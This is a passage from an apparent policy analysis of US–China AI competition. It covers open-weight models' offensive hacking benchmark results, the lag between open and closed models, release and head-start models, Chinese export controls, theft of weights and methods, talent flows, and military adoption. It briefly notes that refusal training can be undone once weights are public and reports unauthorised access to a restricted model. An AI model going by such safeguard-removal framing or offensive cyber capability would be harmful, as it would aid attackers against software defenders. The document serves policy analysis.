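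The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 76% | 32% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
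| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 1 of 10 |

The overall score for the US models comes from The Decoder. GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 on both tests, scoring 24% on ExploitBench and reaching step 11 on average in the simulated network.

Zero out of 41 is a clear failure, though a model with a true success rate of up to about 7% could also produce that result by chance. The single completed attack is more worrying than the average of 17 steps suggests, because an attacker can try again. If the model succeeds one time in ten, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, but one success is weak evidence for that rate. The simulated network also had a deliberately planted attack route, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

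Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Stronger safeguards would have helped only until the weights were published. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A rival state would have the staff to do this. For a state, the model's capabilities therefore matter much more than its safeguards.

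### How long the defenders have

AISI's analysis, published before AISI could run the same tests on Kimi K3, estimates how long open models take to match the hacking ability of closed ones. It used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

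That gives a lag of four to seven months, similar to Epoch AI's average for general ability. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure is based on two models, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

AISI also warns that the lag may not hold for the unusually large jump in hacking ability that came in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's poor results do not show whether it will, because Kimi K3 came out little more than three months after Mythos Preview and would be expected to fall short with a lag of four to seven months. With that lag, open models would be expected to catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November.

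The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* that most thinking about AI policy relies on a few companies controlling who uses their models, and that models like Kimi K3 remove that control. He also expects large benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

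### Who has to wait

Withholding a model delays only those who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. Commey bases a model of release decisions on this point. In it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a rival's model or use a foreign one. The defenders are the many companies, hospitals and volunteer programmers who maintain the world's software, and they mostly lack those options. A developer that withholds a model to slow its adversaries may therefore slow its defenders more.

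Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After one year, 39% of the adversaries (e^−0.95) and 50% of the defenders (e^−0.70) would still lack a substitute. Publishing the model would give it to all of them, so if it is equally useful to both groups, publication would help the defenders more.

In his main calculation, however, Commey assumes that the model is slightly more useful to attackers, at 1.10 units of capability against 0.95. With those figures, publication adds more to the adversaries' expected capability for the first seven months and more to the defenders' after that. A government worried about the next few months could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one planning several years ahead, even if both accepted all the same figures.

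Commey states that all these rates are illustrative. The result depends on whether defenders or adversaries find substitutes faster. If defenders found them at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at only 0.2, publication would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after a year. Nobody has measured either rate. The lag between open and closed models is a poor stand-in, because it doesn't measure how soon a particular spy agency or hospital gets a model it can use.

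### What can reverse the result

The most obvious omission from this comparison is casual misuse by people who would attack a company if the tool were free but would never steal or distil a model to do it. Suppose there are 100 sophisticated attackers, 100 defenders and 100 casual attackers. After a year, publication has given the tool to 50 defenders who would otherwise have had nothing, but also to 39 sophisticated attackers and all 100 casual ones. Each casual attacker may do far less damage than a sophisticated one, so the balance depends on how much harm the casual attackers cause and how much the defenders prevent.

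Publication also cannot be undone, which Commey treats as a one-time loss from release. If that loss is large enough, withholding is better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

He compares four policies, adding up the benefits and harms of each over time. For the last column of the table, he varies 13 of the inputs together, in 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Score with Commey's main assumptions | Share of combinations in which it is best |
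|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Access only through the developer | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

Safeguards help in this model even though experts can remove them, because many casual attackers cannot do so or do not bother to. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse.

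When Commey allowed a wider range of inputs, access through the developer was the best option in 32% of combinations, and when he narrowed the range it was best in 8%. These percentages are shares of input combinations, not probabilities. Access through the developer does much better when casual misuse is severe. Commey also assumed that open release has larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition, and he found that these affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution.

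One case in the paper fits the United States and China fairly well. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another does not reduce its capability and may only deprive defenders. An American company that refused to publish a model no better than Kimi K3 would keep nothing from the Chinese government, although it might prevent some casual misuse.

The argument does not extend to models well ahead of Kimi K3. It also leaves out how much a published model helps a rival build the next one, since Commey counts only the harm and protection that come from using a model. A leading state would care about that help, and including it would make publishing look worse for that state.

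### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can try to get the benefit of release without all of the cost by giving the model to selected defenders first and publishing it later. This works only if the defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey sets μ at 2.5, so that defenders take just under five months on average. With λ at 0.95, a three-month head start succeeds 42% of the time, six months 60%, and a year 70%. No head start, however long, does better than 72%, because some adversaries will always be quicker.

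Slow defenders gain little from a head start. If they finish at a rate of 0.5 and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Commey therefore wants developers to tie the public release to results, such as tested repairs to widely used software, instead of a date. Under his main assumptions, the best head start is 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

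Anthropic carried out the first half of such a plan when it gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Moonshot's 11 days did not give defenders a similar head start, because anyone could pay to use Kimi K3 from the first day.

The length of a head start also depends on what other developers release. If an American company holds back its weights for a year but a Chinese company publishes an equivalent model after five months, the head start lasts five months. A leader that wants to give its defenders more time therefore depends more on the follower keeping its best models closed.

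### Beijing's move towards tiers

China may do some of that for its own reasons. At a round table held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual-property court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control. Developers would only have to register basic open-source models, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. Cheung and Wang, who describe the proposal, also cite a scholar who wants to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

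Leaders of Chinese developers reported no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which doubted that this would last.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48), a draft that adds 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. It exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it does not restrict the published weights of Kimi K3.

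The banned group includes the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also includes AI that generates malicious code. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that exporters would need a licence for the restricted group, which covers models with at least two trillion weights or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion weights.

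For a restricted model, the treatment depends on how it leaves the country. The ministry's spokesperson set out the main cases.

| How a restricted model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not an export |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence, with almost no delay |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
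| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

Oddly, the draft would make it easier for a Chinese company to release a frontier model to the whole world, including the Pentagon, than to install it for one bank in Singapore. It is therefore much less strict on open release than Chen's proposal, which would have required a real security assessment. Still, officials can refuse or delay a licence, even if they intend at first to grant it automatically, and they would know about each release before it happened.

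Size is a crude measure of which models matter. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which the company compares to much larger models, would fall below the size limit. Officials could restrict it only if they decided it had one of the listed abilities.

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final. Within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, and that companies could keep selling as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already available to download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

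When China Briefing published *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) on 2 November, the controls were still proposals, open for public comment until 15 November. The clause that matters most to American defenders is the automatic licence for open release, which would let Chinese developers go on publishing frontier models within months of their American equivalents. If Beijing drops it, the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones could widen, and American companies that rely on Chinese weights would have to find another source.

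## What theft and recruitment transfer

A developer that publishes nothing can still lose its weights or methods to a thief, and its staff to a competitor. Stolen weights are useful immediately. Stolen documents reduce the research needed for later models, and a skilled recruit can go on helping for years.

### Weights and methods

A state could easily find enough chips to run a few copies of a stolen frontier model, though serving millions of users would take far more. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that such a theft could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for China, which trails by months, unless it stole a model far better than any released one.

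The benefit of stolen weights also fades. Suppose China is seven months behind and steals the best American model. Its lag falls to zero, then grows by a month every month as American developers advance. After seven months, Chinese developers would have reached the stolen model's level anyway. Averaged over a year, the theft shortens the lag by about two months, plus whatever China gains by using the model for research or to train other models.

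A stolen method can help with every later model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that this can make a method more valuable than any single set of weights. Suppose China steals a method that it would have taken a year to find, and the method cuts the computing power needed for a given result to a third. If effective computing power grows 52-fold a year, the saving equals log 3 / log 52 = 0.28 years of growth, or just over three months. If training a model with the method takes three months, the theft shortens China's lag by an average of two and a half months over the year.

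So the method is worth slightly more than the weights in this example, although it never cuts the lag by half as much as the weights do on the first day. A method that brought a smaller improvement would be worth much less. A thief also can't use a method without chips, data and engineers, but could sell it to someone who has them.

### What bomb designers could not write down

Documents may leave out much of what a rival needs. The best-known study of this problem is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and pass it on by "impersonal means", such as documents or computer files, and tacit if they can't.

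The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected the hard part to be making plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent.

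They also looked at the countries that built the bomb later. Most took longer than the three years or so that the United States needed, even though more of the physics was public by then, which suggests that written knowledge was not enough. Britain took about five years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But no later programme except perhaps the Soviet one had resources like America's, so money explains some of the difference.

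Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s that gives a different impression. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But they never had to build the bomb, and much of the tacit knowledge is about how to build one.

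### How much spying helped the Soviet Union

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied it. A committee of the US Congress claimed in 1951 that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway's standard history, estimates one to two years. Soviet scientists were also working on a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951.

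Some historians, including Alex Wellerstein, doubt that spying saved even that much time, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build the plants to turn it into plutonium. Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen information, which could have been wrong or planted.

Holloway estimates that without spying the project would have taken five or six years after 1945 instead of four, so the spies cut the time by a fifth to a third. That is a large reduction, but even one of the most successful thefts in history left four years of work. Chips may limit AI development as uranium limited the bomb project. A developer waiting for chips gains little from knowing exactly how to use them.

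### Is AI easier to write down?

AI developers do most of their work in code, which a thief can copy and run. Their experiments also leave records of the settings they tried and the results. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained very briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop thought the attention mechanism, the central idea of the Transformer, could have leaked in a conversation at a party.

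Other methods involve much more code. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, written for particular chips and networks, so a rival with different chips would have to rewrite much of it. Engineers also need judgement to choose which experiments are worth running and to notice early when a large training run is going wrong.

Cottier's history of GPT-3 suggests that this judgement matters less in AI than in weapons design, since a small team with modest experience and enough computing power could have trained a comparable model. But that team would have been repeating published work. Engineers at the frontier have no published work to repeat, so experience probably matters more there. AI coding agents may make experience less important, since they can read a stolen program and help adapt it to other machines.

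### Protecting weights and secrets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security for model weights according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
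| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' security at about level 3, which would not stop a capable state. This is an outsider's estimate, and companies don't publish enough for anyone to check it. According to the same article, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. The group could use the model but did not get its weights, which would have been a much larger loss.

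Companies are tightening their security as their models improve. OpenAI strengthened the protection of its weights and isolated its testing when early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But models that are good at hacking can also help thieves. RAND measured attackers by the people and money they had, and an attacker with such a model may need less of both.

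Anthropic used to say that it would eventually protect its most capable models from theft by states, and AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that no other company had said the same. Anthropic's (2026) new policy, announced in February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It cites RAND's judgement that security level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

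A non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading laboratories is trying to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would keep weights on machines with no connection to outside networks and physically limit how fast data could leave them. At an assumed limit of one megabit a second, copying the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take 130 days, while copying a short document explaining a training method would take less than a tenth of a second.

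Methods are much harder to protect than weights. Experts at the RAND workshop thought even amateurs could often obtain them through people, for instance when an employee talks too freely. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the highest security level, researchers could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

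The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the group could judge the security benefits better than the harm to research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone won't produce this kind of security. A company would bear all the losses from slower research, while the damage from a theft would fall partly on its country.

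### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied over 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, during that time Ding discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

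He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the "international level" in computing infrastructure. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, the state uses such programmes to offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge back to China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stood. The judge described the scheme as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer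 Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three related entities (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

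The Ding case is good evidence that one employee can take a great deal from a leading company over almost a year, but it offers little evidence of how much such a theft helps China. Prosecutors described what Ding took and what he promised investors, but no working supercomputer. Much of the material concerned chips that Google designs for itself, so a Chinese company would have had to adapt it to other hardware or develop similar chips.

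### Other cases

Several other recent cases did not involve China. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking its secrets to a job at OpenAI. That month Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing TSMC's chip-making secrets to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier. In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three engineers with taking secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending some to Iran.

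Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for a US defence contractor, stole eight hacking tools between 2022 and 2025. They ended up with a Russian broker that advertises to the Russian government, among others, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). These tools resemble model weights more than Ding's documents do, because a buyer could use them at once without understanding how Williams's colleagues had made them. However, the tools would lose their value once software makers fixed the flaws they exploited.

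Court cases can't show how common such thefts are, because prosecutors learn only of thefts that someone detects, and companies may prefer not to report them. The most skilful state operations are also the least likely to end in court.

### Where the researchers are

Companies can get much of the same knowledge legally by hiring people. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth in 2022, 47% had been undergraduates in China, but 28% worked there, up from 11% in 2019, while 42% worked in the United States. China was therefore still losing many of the people it trained, but keeping more than before.

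Most Chinese AI researchers who had already moved to the United States stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still doing research in the United States.

Some of those who leave are very senior. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research on its AI models, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December. About a year after Wu's arrival, a ByteDance model was the top Chinese entry on the Arena leaderboard. Wu may deserve some of the credit, but ByteDance also spends more on AI than almost any other Chinese company.

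DeepSeek seems to have relied much less on foreign experience. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, most of them for only a year.

This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek's success depended mainly on knowledge from returning researchers. But counting authors can't rule that out, because one experienced person can teach many colleagues. People who never left China could also read American papers and download Meta's Llama.

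### Visas and passports

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move. A 2020 US proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's armed forces. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. In August, however, President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers abroad. Many technology companies use these visas to hire.

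China wants to keep its AI experts from leaving or sharing what they know. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports described DeepSeek employees handing in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

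These restrictions make it harder for American companies to recruit Chinese staff. They also keep Chinese researchers away from the conferences and informal conversations where they might pick up American methods. Because China is behind, it probably has more to learn from such meetings than the United States does.

### What a ban on foreign researchers would cost

Barring Chinese researchers would close one route for knowledge to reach China, but the United States would lose the work of those who would have stayed. Carnegie's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. If the United States had turned all 100 researchers away, it would have lost the 87 who stayed in order to stop at most 13 from taking their knowledge to China. For this to benefit the United States, each departure would have to do nearly seven times as much harm as each person who stayed did good. Some of those turned away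 would also have gone straight to work for Chinese companies.

The calculation leaves out people who pass on secrets without moving home, as Ding did while he still worked at Google. It is also based on an unusually successful group who arrived by 2019, when China had fewer good jobs in AI. Newer arrivals may be more likely to go back.

Stricter security could have some of the same effect as a ban. US security clearances generally require citizenship, so a laboratory that required clearances for its most secret work would have to exclude many of its researchers from it. Compartmentalisation instead limits what each employee can learn, whatever their nationality. It would have reduced how much Ding stole without keeping anyone out of the country.

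The H-1B programme could provide better evidence. It has long had more applicants than places, and for years the government chose by lottery, so winners and losers differed mainly by luck. Researchers could follow AI specialists from both groups for several years and record where they worked, what they published or patented, and how many joined Chinese laboratories. That would show how much talent the United States loses by turning applicants away and how much of it China gains.

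Measuring what returning researchers bring with them would require data from Chinese laboratories. If a laboratory needed much less computing power to reach the same test score after hiring someone from an American company, and similar laboratories that hired only at home did not improve as much, the recruit's knowledge would be a likely cause. But few laboratories publish how much computing power they use. For the government to compare the harm done by foreign staff with that done by everyone else, American companies would have to report thefts and suspected leaks confidentially, including those that never reach court.

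## From access to a model to military use

In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that China had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025). China's armed forces still have to fit a model to their own data, machines and ways of fighting before it can make them stronger. Anthropic expects this adaptation to take weeks, while Jeffrey Ding expects it to take far longer.

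### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies to AI the adoption-capacity theory he had developed from earlier military innovations. The theory holds that how fast an innovation spreads, and which states gain from it, depend on how much money and reorganisation it requires. The money required depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Reorganisation is hardest when an innovation changes what a force regards as its main job or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

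Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and major organisational change. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it led the world in battleship warfare and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Few other navies followed. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz's 2010 book on the theory, notes that most states preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The Soviet Union had the money and the naval experts but never built a comparable carrier, partly for organisational reasons, according to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

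Nuclear weapons were also very expensive, but armed forces could adopt them with much less reorganisation, and even a crude bomb gave its owner enormous power.

Horowitz expected AI to spread quickly if its military uses stayed close to its commercial ones, which would leave early adopters with only a brief advantage. The advantage would last longer if the important uses required purely military research, or computing power that only the richest states could afford. Open weights have largely removed the cost of getting a capable language model. How much a military has to reorganise depends on the use. An army hospital can let a model draft medical records without changing much else, but an army that lets software propose targets has to change what its officers do.

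### Why copying a fighter takes so long

Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that rising states can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader's weapons, because weapons have become too complex. Many scholars had assumed they could. The Gillis compare Germany's rivalry with Britain to China's with the United States. Britain's battleship Dreadnought entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed only in 2017, at first with Russian engines.

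The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) lists stealth, jet engines and aerospace software among the areas where China lagged. Small faults matter a great deal in such machines. An F-35 has more than 300,000 parts. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one in an aircraft would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^300,000 ≈ 26%

Engineers find such faults through years of testing, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge that spies cannot copy from a file. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) concludes that "shortcuts will go only so far".

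The two cases differ in the countries' economic positions as well as in complexity. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China was still fairly poor when it began work on the J-20. China has since built a second stealth fighter, the J-35, so copying was slow but possible.

This argument is weaker for AI tasks that need little besides the model, such as drafting reports, because a model's weights can be copied exactly and will work equally well on any suitable machine. It is much stronger for a drone that has to find a ship. The drone also needs a good camera, a radio that resists jamming and software that connects them to its controls, and copying the weights provides none of these.

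### What armed forces need besides a model

| Requirement | What a downloaded model doesn't provide |
|---|---|
| Data from the force's own sensors | Sonar recordings of American submarines, for example, which nobody publishes |
| Secure computers | Machines that can run the model on a classified network |
| Integration | Links to radars, radios and weapons that use different message formats |
| Testing | Evidence of how the model behaves when an enemy jams or deceives it |
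| Trained staff | People who can adapt the model and notice its mistakes |
| Willing commanders | Officers who will act on its advice but also overrule it |

If a force works on the rest of a system while it waits for a model, the system is ready when the slower of the two is finished. If the rest takes 36 months, a seven-month wait for the model causes no delay, although the follower's model will still be weaker than the leader's when the system enters service. If the rest takes one month, the same wait delays the system by six months.

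Speed gains in planning also shrink when measured across a whole operation. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. If the claim is true, and gathering information, getting approval and moving forces take another 24 hours, planning becomes 3,600 times as fast but the whole operation only about three times as fast. A model twice as fast would save another 24 seconds.

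The American Maven system took years to develop, starting in 2017 as an attempt to automate the analysis of drone video. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the system, now supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, which did not exist when the project started. A rival that had stolen Claude's weights would still have needed to build the rest of the system, though knowing what had worked might have helped it do so faster.

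At that pace, forces strike a target at least every 86 seconds on average. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each target, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, which would keep 21 analysts busy around the clock for a day. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a more capable model using the same records might well have produced the same error.

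### Chinese military use of open models

Chinese researchers with military ties have adapted American open-weight models since at least 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, describe a paper in which six researchers, some from the Chinese military's leading research academy, turned a version of Llama with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had little means of enforcing them once the weights were public.

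The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or whether anyone was using ChatBIT. They added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair because adapting a trained model takes far less data than training one from scratch, but so few records probably still taught ChatBIT more about military language than about warfare.

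Other projects used closed American models. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on more than 80 papers and patents. In a 2025 paper, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit described using GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then training a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work on classified material inside military networks. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, was far behind the frontier by then, but it was evidently good enough to write the summaries.

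By March 2025 the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of military procurement requests for DeepSeek-based tools from a six-month period. The military's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these requests are a tiny share of the total.

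Records cited by the House committees add later examples, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises.

| Date of notice | What the military wanted |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models for an office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that could run Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network without internet access, to develop software and AI agents |
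| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber training range, including "intelligent attack" |

The May notice names models from four companies, so the buyer did not want to depend on any one of them. If one developer stopped publishing weights, the military could switch to another's or keep using the files it already had.

These documents are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it can do. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. They found no requests for major weapons systems,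 and the public documents do not show which projects produced something the military adopted.

Chinese military researchers have their own doubts. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations that found unstable response times, tests too small to support firm conclusions and tactical advice that was sometimes too aggressive in assigning targets. Some of the enthusiasm also looks careless. One paper suggests that DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones, but the full V3 and R1 models each have 671 billion weights, which would take up about 335 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. A drone would need a much smaller model. In 2024 researchers at the National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video even after losing contact with their operators.

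Horowitz's theory would predict resistance from officers whose authority is at stake. The Chinese military's newspaper has promised for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026) thinks that promise may no longer hold (*China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). Probasco and colleagues suggest that the military is especially interested in AI decision aids because it does not trust its officers' judgement. That distrust could speed up adoption, but officers with poor judgement may also be worse at noticing when the software is wrong.

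Chip controls have a limited effect on these uses, because running a model for a small number of military users takes far fewer chips than training it. Nvidia told Reuters that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so. Researchers at military-linked universities still seem to prefer American chips. Reuters found that 35 of their patent applications over a two-year period mentioned Nvidia's A100, while 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend.

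CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* makes a stronger case for controls. It points out that Chinese companies used American-designed chips to train many of the models China's military is adopting. Restricting chips could therefore delay the next generation of military tools by delaying the commercial models they depend on.

### Which uses need a frontier model

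| Military use | Would a frontier model help much? |
|---|---|
| Medical records and office work | Little, once an open model is reliable enough |
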